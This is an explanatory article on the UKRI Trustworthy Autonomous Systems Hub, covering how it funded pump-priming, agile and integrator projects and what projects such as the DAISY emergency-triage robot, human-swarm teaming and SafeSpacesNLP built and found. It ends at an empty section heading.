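# Pump-priming, agile and integrator research projects of the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

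## How did the hub choose and fund its projects?

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) was a British research centre that studied trust in robots, driverless vehicles, software and other systems that act with little human control. The University of Southampton, the University of Nottingham and King's College London ran it from September 2020 with £11.7 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that pays for much of the country's academic research. The hub coordinated a wider national programme worth about £33 million. It also used part of its own budget to fund short projects that brought engineers and computer scientists together with researchers from the social sciences, arts and humanities. It funded these projects through three streams, agile, integrator and pump-priming, which differed mainly in who could take part.

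*Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (University of Southampton, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that gathers information about its surroundings, learns, adapts and makes decisions with little or no human control. Driverless cars and some automated software fit this definition. Industry was already using such systems in controlled conditions, UKRI (2021) wrote in a call for proposals. It argued that a research programme was needed because the systems could behave in unexpected and harmful ways in crowded settings with many more variables, which could put the public off the technology.

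The programme's name rests on a distinction between trust, which means that people actually rely on a system, and trustworthiness, which means that the system deserves that reliance because it works as expected, keeps within the law and stays under proper oversight. People may trust a system too much, as when a driver dozes behind a lane-keeping system that cannot handle roadworks, or too little, as when passengers refuse a driverless bus with an excellent safety record. The hub wanted systems "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice", according to *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page by Horizon, a digital research institute at Nottingham. Engineers can check trustworthiness through assurance and certification, but trust also depends on what users, companies and the public think. Horizon's page cites genetically modified crops and fracking as cases where public opinion had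 dramatic effects on an industry.

### The hub, the nodes and the parent fund

Alongside the hub, the programme funded nodes, which were larger research projects of about £3 million each on a single theme. UKRI launched six: functionality (led from Bristol), governance and regulation (Edinburgh), resilience (York), trust (Heriot-Watt), verifiability (Leicester) and security (Lancaster). King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) records that seven were originally planned. Seven nodes plus the hub come to £32.7 million, very nearly the programme's total. In February 2021 UKRI opened a separate competition for up to four grants on responsibility, worth up to £3 million altogether. That is about the cost of one node, so these grants probably replaced the seventh node in the budget.

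The hub first had to win its own funding from UKRI, under terms that the drone trade association ARPAS-UK reproduced in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* (2019). Applicants had to send outline proposals by 12 December 2019. An external panel selected which applicants would write full proposals, which then went through postal peer review and an interview. UKRI offered up to £11.7 million "at 80% fEC", meaning 80% of the project's full economic cost, including overheads, which is the share British research councils usually pay. At that rate, £11.7 million would support a hub costing about £14.6 million, with the universities paying the remaining £2.9 million.

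The money for these projects came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, an £831 million UKRI scheme that paid for 34 programmes. One of its aims was to increase interdisciplinary research. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), which UKRI commissioned, found that 90% of the programmes that ran competitions encouraged interdisciplinary bids and that nearly half required them. This seems to have made the published papers more interdisciplinary. On a scale where the world average is 1, the fund's papers scored 1.35 for the variety of their authors' disciplines, against 1.10 for UKRI papers in general. However, only 56% of the fund's projects had published anything by the time of the evaluation, and the score covers all 34 programmes together.

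### Who could take part

In March 2021 Stuart Middleton, a computer scientist at Southampton and a member of the hub's defence and security committee, presented the research programme as four concentric circles. The smallest contained the hub's universities and their partners. The second added the TAS network, including its nodes, the third added all UK research organisations, and the largest added "the world". Alongside the circles, he showed four funding or ideas programmes: agile, integrator, pump-priming and grand challenges.

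The slides label pump-priming "open to UK research orgs" and grand challenges open to the world, but they have no such label for agile or integrator projects. Judging only by their positions in the diagram, agile projects were probably for the hub's universities and partners, and integrator projects for the wider network, where they would join up work across the hub and the nodes. The timing of the agile projects also fits this reading. Horizon's page mentions a kick-off meeting for them in February 2021, before any pump-priming project is known to have started, and a stream limited to insiders could skip a national competition.

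The hub planned to use its grand challenges programme to collect big questions from researchers anywhere, much as the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had done with its Big Ideas scheme, which led to the TAS programme itself. The hub, nodes and partners would then select the best questions and turn them into themes for pump-priming calls, or into agile or integrator projects. Some might lead to new competitions run with UKRI. A researcher in Canada, for example, could therefore help to choose a theme but could not apply for the funding.

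### The pump-priming calls

Pump-priming has the fullest public record of the three streams because it was the only one the hub had to advertise. A pump-priming grant is a small grant to start work that others might later fund. When UKRI announced the hub in June 2020, the University of Southampton (2020) promised calls for these grants to researchers "within and beyond the Hub partners".

According to Middleton's slides, the first call would open after the nodes started in November 2020 and close in January or February 2021, with projects beginning in June. Each grant would be worth £50,000 to £150,000. The hub planned to support early-career researchers testing an idea, work led by industry, foundational research, exchanges and business incubators. The pump-priming page had 532 visits in one week, a lot for a new centre. At least one project started earlier than planned. Horizon's *Trust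 Me? (I'm an Autonomous Machine)* describes a pump-priming study on explaining autonomous systems to the public that ran from April 2021 to April 2022. It must have come from the first round, since bids for the second were not due until November 2021.

Horizon's *TAS Hub Pump priming programme* (2021), a notice of the call, gives more exact terms for the second round. The hub announced the competition on 2 August 2021. Applicants could pre-register from 11 October and submit from 8 November until 16:00 on 24 November. The hub was due to announce the winners in February 2022, and projects had to start between 1 March and 1 April and last 12 months. The call offered 8 to 10 grants of £50,000 to £150,000 each, at 80% of full economic cost. Proposals had to combine disciplines, with particular weight on the social sciences, arts and humanities.

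Winning teams could start a little over three months after the deadline, which was quick for research funding. In UKRI's responsibility competition of the same year, which offered grants of £400,000 to £700,000 over 30 months, the gap was seven and a half months. The dates were probably rigid partly because the money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, to which UKRI attached special conditions on spending and extensions. UKRI also fixed the responsibility projects' start at 1 January 2022 and allowed no slippage. Middleton's slides also include a "strict spend profile" for pump-priming. A team that lost three months to a delayed ethics approval or a late appointment would have lost a quarter of its project time.

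How the hub judged the bids is much less clear. Neither the slides nor the notice of the second call lists criteria, names a panel or describes how reviewers weighed a bid's technical merit against its mix of disciplines. UKRI's procedure for the responsibility grants is well documented. Postal reviewers scored each proposal, applicants replied to the comments, and a panel interviewed those with enough support. Quality and fit to the call counted most, followed by national importance and the strength of the team. But UKRI ran that competition itself, for grants several times larger, so the hub may not have put applicants for £50,000 through the same stages.

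### What the money could buy

There are two figures for the pump-priming budget. Middleton's slides give up to £5 million at 100% of full economic cost, while King's College London gives £4 million. They agree if UKRI paid the usual 80%:

£5 million × 0.8 = £4 million

The slides also include a forecast of 25 to 80 projects over four years. Dividing £4 million by the largest grant, £150,000, gives about 27 projects, and dividing it by the smallest, £50,000, gives exactly 80. Starting from £5 million gives 33 and 100, which match much less well, so the forecast was almost certainly based on the £4 million UKRI would pay. On these terms, a £150,000 grant supports a project that costs £187,500, and the university must pay the other £37,500.

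The second call alone could have committed from £400,000 (eight of the smallest grants) to £1.5 million (ten of the largest). At an average of £100,000 each, the whole budget would have funded 40 projects, or four to five rounds of that size. It is uncertain whether the hub funded that many. The forecast of 25 to 80 projects dates from the start of the programme, and neither the slides nor the hub's showcase programme three years later includes the number of pump-priming awards or the amount spent.

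About a third of the hub's £11.7 million went to pump-priming. The remaining £7.7 million covered agile and integrator projects, public and policy engagement, a doctoral training network, internships, fellowships and the hub's running costs. Middleton's slides do not break that sum down further, so the cost of the agile and integrator streams is unknown.

### The projects

The broadest public list of projects is TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for a two-day event in London that March. It sorts the work by sector and gives the funding stream for only one project, Kaspar Explains, which a speaker's biography describes as pump-priming. That project studied a robot for teaching autistic children. The event covered the whole £33 million TAS programme, including its nodes, so the hub did not necessarily fund every project listed.

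White Rose Research Online, the repository that the universities of Leeds, Sheffield and York share, lists two further projects. Its page *Items where Funder is TRUSTWORTHY AUTONOMOUS SYSTEMS HUB* includes a paper on disabled young people under the grant number TAS_PP_00102, where "PP" probably stands for pump-priming. Another page, *Items where Funder is UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* (2025), includes a pilot in which people used Lego to imagine robotic care.

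For showcase entries, the table lists the presenter's university. A dash means that the source does not give that detail.

| Project | Stream | University | Year | Application area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar Explains | Pump-priming | Hertfordshire | Shown 2024 | Autism education | TAS Hub |
| Trust Me? (I'm an Autonomous Machine) | Pump-priming | – | 2021–22 | Public understanding | Horizon |
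| Study with disabled young people | Probably pump-priming | – | Paper 2025 | Disability | White Rose Research Online |
| Lego pilot on robotic care | – | – | Paper 2022 | Social care | White Rose Research Online |
| DAISY | – | York | Shown 2024 | Hospital emergency triage | TAS Hub |
| Jess+ | – | Nottingham | Shown 2024 | Music and disability | TAS Hub |
| Trustworthy Swarms | – | Bristol | Shown 2024 | Logistics, monitoring, construction | TAS Hub |
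| Evtonomy | – | Southampton | Shown 2024 | Electric-car routing | TAS Hub |
| Citizen Carbon Budget | – | Nottingham | Shown 2024 | Energy and environment | TAS Hub |
| InterNET ZERO | – | Lancaster | Shown 2024 | Resource use of autonomous systems | TAS Hub |
| ASPEN | – | York | Shown 2024 | Forest pests and diseases | TAS Hub |

The table includes no integrator projects because none can be identified with confidence. The slides describe the integrator stream without giving an example, and the showcase programme doesn't mention it by name. Some of the entries listed without a stream may well be integrator projects, but others may be agile projects or the work of a node. DAISY, for example, may be node work, because the researcher who presented it also led the resilience node at York.

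### Responsible AI UK

UKRI put £35 million into a successor, Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which began on 1 May 2023 while the hub was still running. Many of the same people ran it. RAi UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), lists the hub's director, Gopal Ramchurn, as chief executive and the hub's research director, Joel Fischer, as head of research. The head of operations had also managed the hub's operations. RAi UK widened the subject from autonomous systems to AI in general, including the generative models that had become popular in the meantime.

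Like the hub, the new programme ran open competitions for mixed teams, but its grants were larger. In its first year RAi UK distributed £14.6 million through its calls and built a portfolio of 23 projects. If all of that money went to those 23, the average was about £635,000, more than four times the largest pump-priming grant. Projects could also run longer. One of the large "Keystone" projects, on letting people without technical training audit AI systems, is due to last until March 2028. There were more than 370 applications for the 23 places, so about one in sixteen succeeded. Without a matching figure for the hub, it is hard to tell whether its small grants were easier to win.

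The purpose of the funding also changed. Pump-priming helped start new research, whereas RAi UK's first call, for "Impact Accelerator" projects, funded work to put existing research into use. RAi UK later partly returned to smaller, more exploratory projects. RAi UK (2025) describes collaboration grants and enterprise fellowships, including one for early prediction of dementia. The fellowships resemble the business incubators in the hub's original plan. The same report estimates that RAi UK's work had attracted at least £3 million in follow-on funding. Researchfish, the system in which British grant-holders report their results, had recorded £1.9 million by August 2025.

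RAi UK also changed how it chose its research themes. Instead of searching worldwide for grand challenges, it drew three themes from 22 roundtables and from town halls it held in London, Belfast, Cardiff and Glasgow. According to the 2024 report, these discussions directly influenced the funding calls. That is credible for the Keystone call of November 2023, but less so for the Impact Accelerator call, which opened on 7 July 2023, eleven days after the first town hall and two months before the second.

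RAi UK kept the term "integrator". In June 2024 it held an integrator "sandpit", a workshop at which researchers develop joint projects, followed within days by a roundtable with the Keystone teams. In its report, RAi UK refers to "integrator initiatives led by RAi's researchers", which suggests that the core team did the integration work itself, at least in the new programme.

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is the practice of considering a project's social effects, with the people affected, while the work is still under way. The hub treated RRI as part of running a research programme, with its own staff and tools and a plenary session at the 2024 showcase. RAi UK placed it permanently in an "Equities" division, which also oversees equality, diversity and inclusion. Virginia Portillo, who co-chaired the showcase session, became the new programme's coordinator for both. According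 to the page for *PHAWM*, an auditing project funded by RAi UK that runs to 2028, the TAS Hub inspired the team to build RRI into the core of its activities. The team included an RRI exercise in the programme for its launch event in October 2024.

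## What did the health and care projects build and find?

The hub's health and care projects studied machines that patients, carers and hospital staff might have to rely on. In Kaspar Explains, the pump-priming project from Hertfordshire, a child-like robot used causal explanations to tell autistic children why something happened. An agile project on human-robot teams looked at ultraviolet cleaning and robot-assisted surgery. Horizon's *Trustworthy autonomous systems to support healthcare experiences* describes another agile project, on decisions that patients and professionals make together.

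Liz Dowthwaite led that project, which aimed to find out how trust and personal values shape attitudes to AI in two situations. One was the choice of treatment for oesophageal cancer, which patients make in a clinic with their doctors. The other was the monitoring of people's general health at home, including people in vulnerable groups. Values matter because a medically sound recommendation can still be wrong for a particular patient. Someone might refuse the operation with the best survival rate because recovery would take up much of the time they had left, and a system that ranked treatments by survival alone would not account for this. Horizon's page gives the project's aims but no findings.

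A fourth project, DAISY (Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted A&E Triage), took a robot into a working emergency department. The system collects routine information from patients before a clinician sees them. Triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs care, and A&E (accident and emergency) is the British name for an emergency department. According to the Health Research Authority's *DAISY*, a summary of the hospital study, the project tried this because arrivals at England's emergency departments rose by 21% between 2010 and 2019, while hospitals were short of staff.

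DAISY was a pump-priming project. It and a study with disabled young people together won almost £300,000, according to the University of York's *£300k awarded to new projects that will involve end-users to improve trust* (2022), so each probably received close to the £150,000 maximum. Radu Calinescu, a computer scientist at York, led the team with Ol'Tunde Ashaolu, an emergency consultant at York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals. The resilience node later helped fund research on DAISY's rules.

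### How DAISY works

A patient who agrees to use DAISY goes to a bay with a touch screen and some ordinary medical devices. The University of York's project page divides the information that the patient provides into four categories:

- Objective (O): blood pressure, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen, which patients measure themselves.
- Demographic (D): details such as age and sex at birth.
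- Subjective (S): symptoms, which patients report by answering a series of questions.
- Anatomical (A): the parts of the body where they have those symptoms.

An algorithm called dAvInci then compares this information with a set of rules that link it to possible conditions. Townsend, Plant and colleagues (2023), in *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage*, explain that it considers the four categories in parallel and looks for where their results intersect:

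possible conditions = O ∩ D ∩ S ∩ A

Suppose a patient's vital signs fit conditions 1, 2 and 3, the symptoms fit 2, 3 and 4, the site of the pain fits 2 and 3, and the patient's age and sex fit 2 and 5. Only condition 2 is on all four lists, so it is the only one that goes into the report. If dAvInci applies this test strictly, a single wrong entry could remove the correct condition, for example when a patient misreads the thermometer or plays down a symptom.

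The report lists the patient's symptoms and vital signs, possible conditions, and suggestions for tests, referrals and simple treatments such as painkillers. The patient goes back to the waiting room. A clinician reads the report, makes a separate assessment, and accepts, changes or rejects DAISY's suggestions. The system is not for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, according to University of Toronto's *DAISY (The Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted ED Triage)*.

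The York team chose rules written by clinicians so that others could examine how DAISY reached a result and that its decisions would be in line with a human clinician's. A medical expert can also add or edit rules through a separate part of the system. But DAISY can recognise only the conditions that someone has written rules for, and it may repeat the mistakes of whoever wrote them. Toronto's page credits the algorithm to "acute-care clinicians", but York's award notice names only Ashaolu, who also later led the hospital study.

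The robot does little of this work. *Feasibility study to demonstrate patient acceptability and system performance of DAISY* (Waine, 2025) sets out the procedure for staff running the hospital study. A researcher clicks commands on a laptop to make the robot welcome the patient, offer help and say thank you. In between, the patient answers the questions on a tablet. A tablet with the same medical devices might work just as well without the robot, but the study had no tablet-only group for comparison.

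### Turning social norms into rules

The team also needed rules for how DAISY should treat people. SLEEC norms are the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that people expect a system to respect. A norm such as respect for a patient's autonomy is too vague for a machine to follow, so the first step is to match it with something the machine can do. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, show how this worked for DAISY. They matched autonomy and self-determination with two of its capabilities, meeting a patient and explaining the procedure. This gave a requirement in plain English, that DAISY must explain the procedure when it meets a patient, which they then wrote in a formal language:

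`when MeetingPatient then ExplainProtocols`

The language also has words for deadlines ("within"), exceptions ("unless") and fallbacks ("otherwise"). One DAISY rule requires an examination within 30 minutes of meeting the user, unless the patient is stressed. Another forbids examining patients of a certain religion, except in a medical emergency or when the user directs otherwise.

Rules like these can easily clash, especially when lawyers, ethicists and engineers write them together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) reports a test of DAISY's 26 rules, which contained 20 exceptions. One technical and three non-technical contributors had already reviewed the rules by hand. In about 30 seconds, the software found seven problems that they had missed:

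- Five were gaps, where the rules allowed behaviour that the contributors thought they should prevent.
- One was a conflict that arises only in certain situations. For example, one event might forbid an examination for ten minutes, and a second event five minutes later might require one at once.
- One was a redundant rule, which other rules already implied.

The contributors fixed these by adding five rules, refining one and merging one.

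This test treated all the terms in the rules as unrelated. It did not account for "user" and "patient" meaning the same thing for DAISY, whose only users are patients. Feng and colleagues used a large language model to generate such relations. It produced 20 for DAISY, and most of the non-technical reviewers agreed with 15 of them. With these added, the software found four more redundancies and five more conflicts in DAISY's rules. The conflicts were serious because whenever a rule with this kind of conflict is triggered, some rule has to be broken. DAISY's rules accounted for nine of the 13 new problems found across the nine systems in the study.

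In both papers, the people who wrote the rules and judged the results were co-authors, although they worked separately from those who built the software. The tests cover only whether the rules are consistent and complete, not whether the robot obeys them. According to York's award notice, the project would produce an "assurance case", a structured argument, with evidence, that DAISY meets both its medical and its SLEEC requirements, and a consistent set of rules is only the start of that.

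### What nine practitioners thought

In July and August 2022, Townsend and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners who worked, or had worked, in NHS hospitals in England. Their experience of emergency medicine ranged from one month to 22 years. Each interview was a video call lasting 45 minutes to an hour. The interviewers first asked how triage works now, then described DAISY and asked what the practitioners thought of it. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes.

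Most of the practitioners liked the idea. They thought DAISY could take a basic history, get tests ordered sooner and pick out very ill patients in the queue. One suggested that, with enough robots, it might halve the triage nurse's workload. Some thought patients might find it easier to tell a machine than a person about domestic abuse or an embarrassing injury. Others hoped it could question patients in their own language and give staff a report in English.

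The practitioners worried most about what DAISY would miss. Several described patients whose measurements were normal but who looked grey or were unusually quiet, and who turned out to be very ill. DAISY has no rule for recognising such patients. The practitioners also said that patients come to be reassured, and doubted that a robot could reassure them. They raised the cost of maintenance, the security of patients' data, and the difficulties that older people, people with poor hearing and people with strong accents might have. One said they would not use DAISY.

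To trust DAISY, the practitioners wanted to know why it suggested a diagnosis and to see how often its diagnoses matched those of clinicians, although they did not settle on how high the match should be. One expected to double-check everything at first. *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in Emergency Triage*, the manuscript of the same study, also mentions the risk that a clinician who has read DAISY's suggestion might look only for signs that confirm it. The clinician's review would then be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because DAISY's report arrives before the clinician has formed an opinion.

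Townsend and colleagues also measured how positive the practitioners sounded. They split the transcripts into sections of fewer than 500 words and had a language model label the main emotion in each. Joy and love counted as +1, surprise as 0, and anger and fear as −1. Each practitioner's score was the average of these numbers. The mean score was 0.55 for talk about DAISY and 0.24 for the interviews as a whole.

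| Practitioner | Whole interview | Talk about DAISY | Sections about DAISY |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 10 |
| P2 | −0.22 | 0.00 | 12 |
| P3 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 6 |
| P4 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 4 |
| P5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 4 |
| P6 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 5 |
| P7 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 7 |
| P8 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 11 |
| P9 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.55 | – |

Eight of the nine interviewees scored higher when talking about DAISY than over their whole interviews. The exception, P4, was worried about missed non-verbal cues, patients not seeing a human, and whether DAISY could explain its diagnoses. The two means understate the contrast, because the whole-interview mean includes the talk about DAISY. Excluding that talk leaves 74 positive, 57 negative and two neutral scores, which average about 0.13.

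Even so, the scores are weak evidence that practitioners would accept DAISY. Only nine practitioners took part, and P4's and P5's scores for DAISY rest on four sections each. DAISY was still under development, so the practitioners had to imagine using it. The subject may also have affected the language model's scores, because people describing a crowded emergency department will talk about delays, pain and danger, while people imagining a helpful machine will talk about what it might improve. Ashaolu and Calinescu, who led the project, also co-wrote the study.

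Townsend and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the imagined prototype, but suggest that the findings can apply to other medical AI systems and to other fields. The scores don't support such a broad claim. The interviews are more useful for identifying what to test, starting with how often DAISY agrees with clinicians.

### The study at Scarborough Hospital

DAISY's first test with emergency patients took place at Scarborough Hospital. ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), an entry in a public registry of clinical studies, describes a single-site, non-randomised feasibility study with a planned 100 patients. The entry lists the hub's grant and a local hospital charity as sources of funding. According to York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system*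 (2025), a legacy from Elsie May Sykes made the pilot possible. The hub's money therefore seems to have paid mainly for the earlier work.

Patients had to be at least 18 and well enough to take part. Each spent up to 30 minutes with DAISY in a private cubicle while a researcher watched, and then answered five questions about the experience. The researcher filled in a form on how engaged the patient had been. Patients kept their place in the normal queue, and clinicians treated them based only on their own diagnosis. This protected patients from DAISY's mistakes, but it meant the study could measure only how long a session takes, not whether DAISY shortens waiting times.

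The objectives and outcomes in the study's registry entry do not fully match. The primary objective is to find out whether patients accept DAISY, but the primary outcome is whether DAISY generates a report. Patients' views are a secondary outcome. If a patient hated the experience but finished the questions, DAISY would still generate a report. The entry also lists agreement between DAISY's report and the clinician's opinion as an objective but not as an outcome.

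The study's record in a second registry, the American ClinicalTrials.gov, fits the stated aim better. In the copy on Syfrah (2024), a site that republishes such records, the primary outcome is acceptability, measured by patients' feedback scores. Duration, engagement and agreement with clinicians are secondary outcomes. The team could therefore call the study a success according to one registry record and a failure according to the other.

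On any measure the team uses, these patients were probably more likely to be satisfied than emergency patients in general. They had volunteered, they were not in urgent danger, and they could use a touch screen in English, either alone or with a carer's help. The session was silent, so the study could not test the practitioners' hopes for other languages or their worries about accents. Some patients had already seen the triage nurse, which gave them a chance to rehearse their answers. Waine's procedure offers a partial check on selection bias. Staff had to record everyone who declined, and the reason if the patient gave one, so the team should be able to report the number of refusals.

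The study was also too small to establish that DAISY is safe. It eventually enrolled 156 patients. Even if DAISY had made no dangerous error with any of them, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would be about

3 ÷ 156 ≈ 1.9%

or roughly one patient in 52. In a department that sees hundreds of patients a day, that could mean several dangerous errors daily. The practitioners who wanted proof that DAISY "does not miss anything" would need a much larger study, and one that included sicker patients.

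The hospital study also came much later than York had suggested. In March 2022, the university announced that the team would evaluate the prototype "in a real A&E setting". The hub's grants in that round lasted 12 months, so the project's funding should have ended by about April 2023. The study received a favourable ethics opinion only in June 2024. The edit history in an earlier version of the ISRCTN entry shows that its start was then postponed from December 2024 to January 2025, and again to February.

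The registry gives 21 February 2025 as the date of first enrolment, almost three years after the announcement. That may be a planned date, because someone entered it the day before. Syfrah's copy of the American record gives 17 March, the day the hospital announced DAISY's arrival. Enrolment was due to take about six months but ran until 31 March 2026.

Calinescu's institute was still exhibiting DAISY in February 2026. The University of York's *Institute for Safe Autonomy showcases research at Demo Day* (2026) lists it among the highlights of an event for university staff. The registry entry of 8 April 2026 records the study as complete but has no results. The team had intended to publish them in a peer-reviewed journal by 30 June 2026. It does not plan to share the underlying data, for intellectual property reasons, so other researchers will not be able to check how often DAISY and the clinicians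 agreed.

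## What did the projects on swarms, online safety, vehicles and the environment find?

Trust Me? (I'm an Autonomous Machine), a pump-priming project at Nottingham and Lancaster, aimed to find out what trust involves across autonomous systems in general, whereas the practitioners who assessed DAISY judged one machine for one task. The team began with an online workshop for experts and planned to use their views later in consultations with the public.

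*Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) says 22 experts took part, although the list of participants has only 21 entries: 15 people from universities, five from industry and one from the media. They met on Zoom for about three and a half hours. In three groups, they drew "trust maps" of particular systems, showing the people and organisations involved, their connections and the main issues. The full group then condensed the maps into a few general statements. The organisers put people from industry in every group because they thought real examples would mean more to the public than abstract discussion.

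The main conclusion was that trust is a "distributed concern" that depends on many relationships besides the one between user and machine. One participant, a chief technology officer, was building a system that recommends services such as doctors or mechanics based on what a user's friends think of them. The user has to trust the friend's judgement and trust the software to pick the right friend. Someone might praise a bad mechanic out of loyalty, and a recommendation for a particular doctor might reveal something private about the friend who made it. The officer said the company could hold the friend responsible for bad advice, but admitted that this might be a poor excuse, since the software chooses whose opinion to show.

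Regulators worry that a drone will fall from the sky or hit a building, while many members of the public worry about who sees its pictures, even when the drone uses its camera only to avoid obstacles and then deletes the images. A more reliable drone would reassure the regulators but not the people who fear surveillance. Human supervision might reassure both, but one researcher at the workshop cited evidence that when a human oversees the system, people blame that person more for a mistake.

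The conclusion is plausible, but the workshop was not a strong test of it. The organisers had asked participants to map connections between people and organisations, so they were likely to find that trust depends on many connections. Most of the participants were academics, and the technology officer supplied a large share of the detailed examples.

### Human-swarm teams

An agile project at Southampton studied human supervision of a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate with each other without a central controller. Mohammad Soorati, a swarm roboticist there, presented the project at a conference in summer 2021, and *Trusting Machines?* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2021) summarises his talk. A swarm is robust because no single robot is essential. If five of 100 drones fail, the other 95 can cover for them, and operators can usually add or remove drones without much effect on performance.

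The same design makes a swarm hard for one person to understand. Each drone has only part of the information, so none can give the operator an overall picture, and nobody can follow 100 drones individually. Swarms are also poor at urgent decisions. Soorati's solution was for a person to make those decisions and guide the search. In the example, drones would locate hurricane survivors, assess their condition and help to evacuate them. Limited communications would force the drones to compress their data, which would give the operator even less information.

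According to the University of Southampton's *Trustworthy human-swarm partnerships in extreme environments*, the team worked with partners and potential users to decide what operators needed. Their software estimated the swarm's state and recommended actions, and they evaluated its trustworthiness in a user study on a simulator. The operator therefore depends on the software for both information and advice. If a recommendation is based on a mistaken estimate, the display may contain the same mistake, and the operator will have no easy way to notice it.

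Later research with hub support looked at what makes supervision difficult. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied display quality and task density. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) deals with swarms that grow or shrink, and draws on earlier research into how a person's past workload affects later performance. An operator might cope differently with 20 drones after supervising 50 than after supervising five.

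A separate pump-priming project built HARIS, an online simulator for testing whether a human improves a swarm's performance. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023) compares untrained people working with a swarm against a fully autonomous swarm, using a score that combines speed and accuracy. It reports that adding the human improved performance, but the size of the gain depends on how the score weighs speed against accuracy. Suppose a team finds nine out of ten casualties in 20 minutes, while the swarm alone finds seven in 10 minutes. The team scores higher only if missed casualties count heavily enough relative to delay. Trained operators might do better, but a real disaster would also put them under stress that a simulator can't reproduce.

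Soorati later led a project on explaining swarms to their operators. The University of Southampton's *XHS* describes its main goal as a system that assesses how critical a situation is and then decides what to display, how, when and why. This could reduce an operator's workload, but it would also give the software more control over what the operator knows. If the system mistook a critical situation for a routine one, it might leave out the information that would have shown the mistake.

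### Links with defence

The hub held the 2021 conference with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, and Soorati's talk was in a workshop on defence and security. Middleton presented the workshop with Alec Banks, a senior scientist at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency. Banks also chaired the defence panel at the 2024 showcase. The hub's programme lists panellists from Dstl, Cranfield University and the arms companies Thales and BAE Systems. The same session included a talk from Flyby Technology on using drones to "trailblaze the future of warfare".

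In September 2022 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a network of organisations that wants new international law on autonomous weapons, published an investigation of 13 British research institutions. Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*, identified at least 65 projects that could contribute directly or indirectly to such weapons, and judged 17 of them higher risk. They gave the hub their middle rating, amber, which covers research with both civilian and military uses that might contribute to autonomous weapons if nothing prevents it. They noted that the hub's more than 60 partners included the Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, QinetiQ and Thales.

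The entry on the hub contains no allegation that the hub worked on weapons and no assessment of its individual projects. An amber rating is also weak evidence about any one project, since the investigators' example of medium risk is software for self-driving cars. The swarm project might have received a worse rating if assessed by itself. Griffiths and colleagues rated another swarm project with Southampton researchers as higher risk, partly because Thales was a partner, although its stated purpose was also disaster response. An interface that helps one person search a flooded town with many drones could probably also help a soldier search for targets.

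Southampton had answered a request from the campaign in August 2021, more than a year before the report came out. The university said it had always turned down work on designing or developing weapons and had never received funding to work on lethal autonomous weapons. This does not settle the disagreement, because the campaign was also worried about civilian research that someone else might later adapt. Griffiths and colleagues wanted universities to control what partners and buyers do with their results. They found no mention of autonomous weapons or military research in the research ethics policies of any of the 13 institutions. Southampton told them it reviewed proposals in this area but did not intend to write a more specific policy on weapons.

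### SafeSpacesNLP

The defence and security workshop also included SafeSpacesNLP, an agile project to make online forums safer for children. NLP stands for natural language processing, the use of software to analyse text. The team worked with Kooth, a free online service that offers young people in the UK counselling, self-help material and moderated forums.

Nichele, Lavorgna and Middleton (2022) interviewed 12 Kooth staff, some individually and others in groups, to find out what moderators needed for *Identifying key challenges and needs in digital mental health moderation practices*. Moderators review posts before other users can see them. They may remove risky passages, keeping as much of the young person's wording as they can, and contact the writer privately. They also check whether a post suits the writer's age group. For example, a question about free condoms is acceptable from a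 16-year-old but would worry them from an 11-year-old.

The staff said their biggest problem was time. They might deal with 10 to 100 submissions in a shift, and one user in immediate danger could take up the whole shift. Some wanted software to highlight words such as "suicide" or pick out high-risk posts. Another suggested an automatic check for usernames that also appear on social media, since these could reveal who a user is.

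A word highlighter would help only with explicit posts, but young people also express distress through metaphors, poems and local slang. One moderator, while handling several things at once, missed the underlying tone of a short post that broke no rules. Automated replies might create a new problem, because users already ask whether the staff are robots, and the staff work hard to show that they are human. The interviews may understate the difficulties, since Kooth's head of research and evaluation helped to recruit volunteers. Even so, some volunteers complained that performance targets added pressure to emotionally draining work.

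*SafeSpacesNLP* (Middleton and Nichele, 2022) sets out a plan for a dataset of 200,000 Kooth posts. The team would first build a vocabulary of mental health terms from about 500,000 Reddit posts and from medical sources. Software would use the vocabulary to label the Kooth posts, and people would correct the labels. People would also label each post's mood and mark "moments of change", when a writer's mood shifts. A classifier trained on these labels could warn moderators early.

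The team planned two ways for people to stay involved in training:

- In active learning, the classifier selects the posts it is least certain about, and people label them.
- In adversarial training, people supply difficult examples to expose its mistakes.

Both methods focus scarce expert time on the cases where the classifier is weakest. But the team scheduled these experiments to start in June 2022, and the project was due to end that August, or on 30 June according to Horizon's *SafeSpacesNLP*. That left three months at most, which is little time for moderators to come to trust a new tool.

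### What the classifiers learned

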